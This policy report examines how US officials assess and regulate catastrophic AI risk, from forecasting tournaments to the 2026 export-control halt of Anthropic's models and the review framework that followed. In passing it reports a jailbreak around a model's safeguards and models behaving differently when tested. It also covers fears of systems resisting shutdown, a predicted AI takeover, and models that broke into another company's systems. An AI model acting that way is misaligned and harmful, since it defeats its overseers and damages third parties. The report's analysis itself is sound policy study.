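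The researchers listed ways to reduce the danger from AI, including pausing its development until safety protocols exist. They recommended more research, more international cooperation, and detailed plans for the hazards with adequate evidence, but they did not recommend a pause. Homeland Security could not have ordered one under the Act.

Both parties supported the law (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024), but there is little public sign that agencies have finished the survival strategy or held the exercise. FEMA was supposed to lead much of this work, but its own future has been uncertain. In January 2025, President Trump called for its dissolution in its current form (Congressional Research Service, *The FEMA Act of 2025*, 2026).

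### Whether to publish a number

Willis and colleagues gave two main reasons for not centring their assessment on probabilities. The first was that there was too little evidence for several of the hazards, and asking experts for their best guesses would not fix that. The second was that putting all six hazards on one scale would hide how different the evidence was, since an eruption rate comes from geology and a figure for AI comes from opinion.

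They preferred to describe how each disaster would unfold, so that planners could see where to intervene. Their example was a severe solar storm that damages the electricity grid. A government could shield equipment, stockpile spare transformers or store food, and each measure would help regardless of the storm's exact probability. But the government would still need some idea of how likely the storm is to decide how much to spend on transformers.

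*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) had already argued against declining to estimate probabilities. Officials' decisions reflect a judgement about risk even when officials state no probability, just as a pedestrian's choice to cross a road or wait reflects a judgement about the traffic. If officials say that nobody can put a probability on a disaster, they will still approve a budget, and anyone can use Posner's method to work out the probability it implies.

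Officials cannot avoid acting on some estimate, as this argument shows, but the estimate may still be poor. The best compromise may be to publish a range and grade the evidence behind it, as Willis and colleagues partly did. A range from negligible to 80 per cent could not serve as a legal trigger, but it could still justify an inexpensive precaution that would be worth its cost at a probability of 1 in 1,000, provided officials thought the lowest estimates unlikely.

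### Reviewing action but not inaction

In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) argues that better calculations would achieve little unless the government changed when it used them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews important regulations before agencies issue them. An agency drafts a rule and estimates its costs and benefits, then OIRA checks the estimates and can ask for changes or send the rule back.

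However, the agency chooses which rules to write. If it never proposes a rule on engineered viruses, OIRA has nothing to review, even if the rule would have saved far more than it cost. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore stop a bad regulation, but it almost never leads an agency to propose a good one.

The courts have the same bias. Judges often strike down new rules that companies challenge. Someone who wants a rule can petition an agency and sue if it refuses, but judges usually defer to the refusal. In a well-known exception, the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the EPA had the authority to regulate greenhouse gases, after the agency had turned down a petition to do so.

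OIRA's reactive role matters more if agencies sometimes regulate too little, since OIRA would then need to do more than restrain them. Livermore disputed the economist William Niskanen's claim that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and powers. He argued that their pay does not rise with their budgets, that companies often lobby to have no rules at all, and that some agency heads have wanted to shrink their own agencies. He thought catastrophic risks were especially easy to neglect because it was often unclear which agency was responsible for them. In 2022 no agency had a leading role in dealing with dangers from advanced AI, although the Commerce Department has since begun testing models.

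Livermore also thought government inaction was much more likely than government action to make a catastrophe worse. The flu experiments of 2011 are a partial exception, because the government funded them. But OIRA did not review the grants either, because research grants are not regulations.

### Prompt letters and the regulatory lookback

OIRA had occasionally taken the initiative. Under George W. Bush, its administrator John Graham sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular actions. In one, he asked for a study of defibrillators in workplaces. In another, he asked the FDA to move ahead with labels showing the trans fat in food. Livermore considers the trans fat letter perhaps the most successful. Graham also used a letter to urge agencies to reconsider several dozen existing rules that he thought too costly.

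Barack Obama's administration went further in 2011, when he ordered every agency to review its existing rules and decide which to change or repeal. Agencies had 120 days to send OIRA a preliminary plan. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA at the time, later reported that agencies had identified several hundred changes worth billions of dollars. Livermore admits that both efforts were partly political and may have distracted agencies from better projects. He uses them only as evidence that OIRA can prompt agencies to act when a president wants it to.

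His Catastrophic Risk Review would apply the same approach to dangers that threaten "the continued viability of the national community". A president would start it with an executive order, for which he drafted the wording:

1. OIRA sets up a working group from across the government.
2. Each agency sends the group a preliminary plan for finding and examining the catastrophic risks within its responsibilities.
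3. The public comments.
4. Within 300 days of the order, the group recommends new regulations or laws.

After this first effort, the government would update the review regularly. The group could also propose research funding or better methods of analysis. Livermore wanted it to judge options by their net benefits rather than by the precautionary principle, which he thought would conflict with OIRA's purpose. He also warned that the office was already overworked and would need more staff.

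The review would have produced only recommendations, which an agency could have ignored much as it could ignore a prompt letter. OIRA can hold up a regulator's rule restricting a dangerous technology, but has no power to halt the technology itself. Livermore's plan would have required the office to look for missing rules without letting it write them. No president has issued the order.

Phillips-Robins made three related proposals in the same month. Every agency with a relevant risk would send OIRA an annual plan, including expert estimates of the danger and ideas for reducing it. Non-binding principles would discourage agencies from ignoring a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. Finally, Circular A-4, the government's guide to cost-benefit analysis, would include guidance on assessing catastrophic risks. Agencies would still calculate costs and benefits,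 but they would also have to justify their choice in words when the result depended on a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss.

The annual plans would have corrected a weakness in the 2022 Act, which allows ten years between reports. They would also have assigned each estimate to an agency that could regulate the danger. But such an agency would have had a reason to keep its estimates low, since Congress might ask why it had not acted on a high one.

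### A trillion dollars in 500 years

Circular A-4 also tells agencies how to discount, which means giving less weight to costs and benefits that come later. The usual formula is

present value = L / (1 + r)^t

where L is the future loss, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss happens. Livermore gives the example of a trillion-dollar harm 500 years from now, discounted at 5 per cent. Since 1.05 multiplied by itself 500 times is about 39 billion, the harm is worth $1 trillion divided by 39 billion, or a little over $25 today. An agency that followed this arithmetic would refuse to spend $30 to prevent it.

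The reasoning behind the formula is that $25 invested at 5 per cent would grow to about a trillion dollars in five centuries, enough to compensate the victims. But no investment has reliably earned that return for so long, and money cannot compensate people who never exist because of an extinction.

The result is extremely sensitive to the rate. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 used 7 and 3 per cent, though it let agencies add a calculation at a lower rate for effects on future generations. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a standard rate of 2 per cent, falling further for the distant future. At constant rates, a trillion-dollar harm has these present values:

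| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | $508 billion | 0.2 cents |
| 5 per cent | $614 billion | $25 |
| 3 per cent | $744 billion | $380,000 |
| 2 per cent | $820 billion | $50 million |

Cutting the discount rate from 7 to 2 per cent multiplies the present value of a harm 500 years away by about 25 billion, but raises that of a harm ten years away by only about 60 per cent. Discounting is therefore a serious problem for nuclear waste or slow climate change, but not a good excuse for neglecting an engineered virus or an AI system that might cause a disaster within a decade. This supports Livermore's view that the main obstacle is the lack of any duty to look for such risks.

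In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and restore the 2003 version, which has higher discount rates. The same order told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. This requirement applies to regulations that restrict dangerous technologies, unless they fall under one of the order's exceptions, such as national security, or the budget office exempts them. Livermore had criticised a two-for-one requirement from Trump's first term because it ignored whether the repealed regulations did more good than harm.

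## How well catastrophic risks can be forecast

RAND's researchers declined to give their own probability of an AI catastrophe. A law that halted a technology once its estimated danger passed a threshold would require someone to estimate that probability, and developers would challenge the estimate in court. The most thorough attempt to obtain such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022.

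### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants were split roughly equally between superforecasters and domain experts. The superforecasters had records of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The domain experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Everyone forecast alone at first, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers over four stages. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

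Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
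| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Participants with low estimates for AI stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in the Sahara and in uncontacted tribes. Those with high estimates replied that an advanced system might stop people from switching it off, and that one careless developer could be enough.

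In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants argued for four months and hardly anyone changed their mind. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

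Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Another doubted that written comments suited such complicated questions. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect which experts agreed to take part.

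The Forecasting Research Institute ran another study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The institute asked them to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

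### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 3 per cent chance happen about 3 per cent of the time. Tournaments also use scoring rules, which reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. A common one is the Brier score,

score = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster believes the true probability is p, she expects a score of

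p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is lowest when f equals p. She does best by reporting what she believes, and statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

The Brier score does not reward honest forecasts of human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to calculate the score, so a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of f can only receive f², the score for survival. Lower scores are better, so she gets the best score by reporting zero, whatever she believes.

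Survival would not settle the disagreement either, because both sides expect it, as with the colliders. Telling an estimate of 0.4 per cent from one of 3 per cent would take roughly 100 independent, equally likely dangers. The chance that none of them happened would be 5 per cent if the true chance of each were 3 per cent, and 67 per cent if it were 0.4 per cent.

Forecasters therefore need indirect evidence of who is right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a new generation of forecasting tournaments that would still hold participants accountable for their short-term accuracy while trying new ways to advance debates about the long term.

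### What the short-range questions showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
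| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four AI questions are closely related, though, so a single mistake about the speed of progress could have caused the errors in all four answers. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about some other technologies. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

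Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. An official forecaster should therefore consult many people and check their answers against a forecast that extends the trend.

The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of views about long-run dangers as the least accurate quarter, so the results do not show whose extinction forecasts to trust. Someone who predicts test scores well can still be wrong about what a very capable AI system would do.

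### Conditional forecasts and reciprocal scoring

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for a conditional forecast of how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and still six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do, not when it would arrive.

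The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional forecasts more heavily in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey that started in 2025. The survey in May and June 2026 described a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow future and 10 per cent in the rapid one. An official can move between the two figures after seeing which future is arriving, but only one of the forecasts can be tested, because only one of the futures will happen.

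The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers would not be known until 2030 or later. Participants were scored on how closely they predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, because someone who understands other people's reasoning may also judge the question well. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 per cent. The top fifth of experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 per cent.

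Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters won mainly by predicting one another, which may show only that they belong to a small community. Reciprocal scoring also cannot reveal an error that everyone shares, and both groups made the same error about AI progress. The results are also easy to misread. The institute had to correct a figure in its 2025 report on the expert panel because the report presented a forecast of the panellists' opinions as a plain probability. Readers discussed the correction in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

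### Ord's table and the definition of disaster

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. This is the total from a table that lists each danger separately. Hadshar compares Ord's figures with the superforecasters'.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
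| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |

Ord's definition is broader because it includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. This may explain much of the gap for AI, since a system that took control might leave many people alive. It is a less plausible explanation for engineered pathogens, where the estimates differ by a factor of more than 300.

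He presented the figures as his own judgement and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. They also allow for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce these dangers. A trigger must instead be based on the probability of catastrophe if the work continues. If the officer's estimate assumed that the government would halt anything dangerous, it would be too low to trigger the halt.

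How a catastrophe is defined can affect a forecast more than who makes it. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on the institute's own panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent. MIT counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, whereas the panel's definition required about 800 million deaths.

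Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of its employees thought that the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament had not tested this.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of reducing many considerations to one invented number. One of his examples is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Harford has a point if such numbers are treated as measurements, but Phillips-Robins's reply to officials who decline to give a number also applies here.

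### The revisions of 2026

Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

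Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

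The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its AI timelines several times within a year. In January 2026 its forecasters had just moved their dates later, putting superintelligence in 2034 (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). In April they moved the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks about a year and a half earlier (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August they made only small changes and felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

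Then on 10 November they announced that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now caused around 80 per cent of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration this large below 4 per cent.

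METR's estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave speeds between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR also removed the evidence for its view that growth in computing power could not explain the change when it prepared the public version. A court or legislature would want to see that evidence before accepting a halt.

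Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), a round-up that also covers the sceptics, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause. Most of these revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, which a forecaster can revise without changing her view of how dangerous it will be. But the panel's estimate of the danger was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, so an official could not ignore the revisions. An officer who published a table only each January would have printed the later dates in 2026 and waited a year to correct them.

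Automated forecasts could shorten the wait. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Alexander says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that we don't yet know how well they handle conditional ones. Forecasting extinction weekly instead of annually also doesn't make the forecasts easier to check.

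### A fixed trigger between two estimates

Suppose a law suspends the largest AI projects if the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 exceeds 1 per cent. An officer would have to stop the work if they relied on the tournament's experts, who put the risk at 3 per cent, but not if they relied on its superforecasters, who put it at about 0.4 per cent.

Combining the two groups does not help much:

- The ordinary average of 0.4 and 3 is 1.7 per cent, which triggers a halt.
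- The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is the square root of 0.4 × 3, or about 1.1 per cent. This also triggers a halt, but only just.
- A geometric mean that gives the superforecasters twice the weight of the experts is about 0.8 per cent, and the work continues.

No evidence shows which method is right, so whoever picks the panel and the formula effectively decides the outcome. Panellists who know the threshold could also skew their answers to get the result they want, and scoring their forecasts would not reveal this. The outcome also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A range of 0.4 to 3 per cent counts against developers if they must show that the risk is below 1 per cent, but in their favour if the authority must show that it is above 1 per cent.

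The disagreement matters less when the measure is cheap. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If a halt removed one hundredth of the danger, it would be worth $3.2 trillion under the halting rule on the lower estimate and $24 trillion on the higher one. A halt costing $1 trillion would then be worthwhile on both estimates, and one costing $10 trillion only on the higher. An officer could publish both figures and list the measures that are worthwhile on each, which would be more useful than a single number above or below a threshold.

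### Triggers based on capability

If a law restricts models based on a test result, officials have to agree on that result but not on the probability of extinction. For example, the law could forbid the release of any model that helps untrained people grow a dangerous virus in a supervised laboratory trial, until the developer adds safeguards that stop the model from helping.

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them did not expect this before 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the study appeared. A trigger for intervention would therefore have worked only if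 it was tied to the test result rather than to the specialists' predicted dates.

The test still relies heavily on judgement. Somebody has to decide which abilities are dangerous, and the specialists' increase from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent was an opinion. A model that solves written problems may not much help a person who lacks basic laboratory skills. A low score is weak evidence of safety, because testers may not have found the best way to prompt the model, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Officials also have to decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which can reopen the argument about probabilities.

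Public bodies must also set their triggers below the dangerous level, by a margin that depends on how fast AI improves. One of METR's tests measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. The best result was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If the best score can double between one published result and the next, a trigger set at more than half the dangerous level may not be reached until a model has already passed that level.

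## Official review of AI models in the United States and the European Union

By the end of 2026 both the US government and the European Commission were examining the most capable AI models, though neither did so by estimating the probability of a catastrophe. American officials measure how well a model can hack, while European law starts from the amount of computation used to train it.

In June 2026 the United States forced two frontier models off the market within hours, although it has no statute on such models. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn under an EU statute, but in December it was still preparing to investigate two companies.

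### From voluntary tests to an executive order

In 2023 the Biden administration founded an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and directed it towards national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Its testing depends on agreements with developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's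 heavy hand* (2026). CAISI can tell a developer what it has found but cannot forbid a release.

A month earlier Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to a small group of partners. The White House responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. Much of the order is about defending government networks. It also created a clearinghouse through which officials and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

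Section 3 deals with new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may then, if it wishes:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
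- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release. They are a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would meet the terms.

CAISI does not appear in the order. The agencies in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but the NSA decides what is covered. Intelligence officers probably know more than standards officials about how an enemy would use a hacking tool, though they publish much less. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus, or that resisted its developer's control, would fall below the threshold if its hacking ability were mediocre.

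The Congressional Research Service lists other weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, 30 days may not be long enough to find the danger, and the order provides no new money. Federal computers holding sensitive details about the models could also attract thieves.

Under the clause that companies had most wanted, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and a later clause preserves every power that other laws give to federal agencies, so the order does not rule out blocking a model. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

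### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department. Anthropic says the letter barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed explanation beforehand (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

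Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a jailbreak in Fable, a way around the safeguards that stop it from giving dangerous help. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about the vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too.

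An official told Axios' *Scoop* (June 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington and worked with officials on the models' security. The department lifted the controls at the end of June.

The halt was quick and temporary, and it apparently led to better safeguards. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was necessary, because the government published neither the letter nor the evidence. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Restricting only Fable would make sense if the jailbreak had made its abilities unusually easy to misuse, but Anthropic denied this.

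### Approval in practice

A Senate bill would require approval before AI models are released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, describes the bill as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". No published rule requires such approval, so the remark presumably refers to how the government handled Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's.

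OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a preview for about 20 vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The preview ended when the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*), and OpenAI launched it on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

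The government then took a larger part in choosing the early users. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked which companies could try their strongest models first. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans, who said future partners would need explicit government approval through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the partner programme may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

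The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licence. It argues that the steps together amount to one, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI received its request.

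This fairly describes how OpenAI and Anthropic had to behave in the summer of 2026, but it is less certain that the system would bind a company determined to resist. OpenAI agreed to the request, so the government did not have to show what law it would have used.

### What export law can reach

The government has not named its legal basis for the Anthropic letter. Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* both identify the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside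 the United States as an export to that person's country.

How well this law fits an AI model depends on what the department meant to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| What the department controls | How well export law fits | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model | Well, since they are the technology itself | Anthropic's foreign staff, because ordinary users never receive the weights |
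| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguably, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who get past the safeguards |
| Any use of the model | Doubtfully, since using software over the internet has not usually counted as an export | All foreign users |

Anthropic's account suggests that the department chose the broadest control, which has the weakest legal support. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access. Just Security adds that the power to issue "is informed" letters covers activities that may help to develop weapons of mass destruction. If the department relied on this power, it presumably had to link a jailbreak that revealed software flaws to such weapons.

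A court might never settle these questions. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have needed another ground to sue, such as a constitutional claim. It also had a strong commercial reason to negotiate instead.

The power also has a practical limit. Export law restricts foreigners' access, and the letter stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A company that verified its customers' citizenship might have kept serving Americans.

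Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the letter that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to set the standards and procedure for such a power, and several bills now before Congress are intended to do this.

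### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for the voluntary review. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official said the agencies had finished on time, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies sent representatives to Washington the next day to discuss the framework.

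Axios's *Scoop* (August 2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people who had heard the details. The framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. The models stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on who can use them and detailed records of who does. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

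Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies had read the rules, while most open-source developers had not.

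There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA. These reasons do not justify hiding who conducts the review, how long it takes or how a company can contest the result, and the order did not classify the framework.

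Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, may matter more than the secrecy. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that, according to CNBC, largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If a criminal can download a model that is equally good at hacking, delaying an American model prevents little harm, and the s of the halting rule is close to zero. A short delay is more useful while the American model is clearly ahead, because banks and hospitals can use the time to repair their software.

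### The Super Intelligence Force and its accord

Reviewing a model before release does not prevent harm the model causes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases.

At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on "super intelligence", the administration's name for the most advanced AI (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company would have internal controls, internal risk reviews and outside auditors, and that its board would independently study the auditors' reports (IANS (2026), *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Open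 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to decide what the government's own role should be. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and officials from the defence department and the federal personnel office. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

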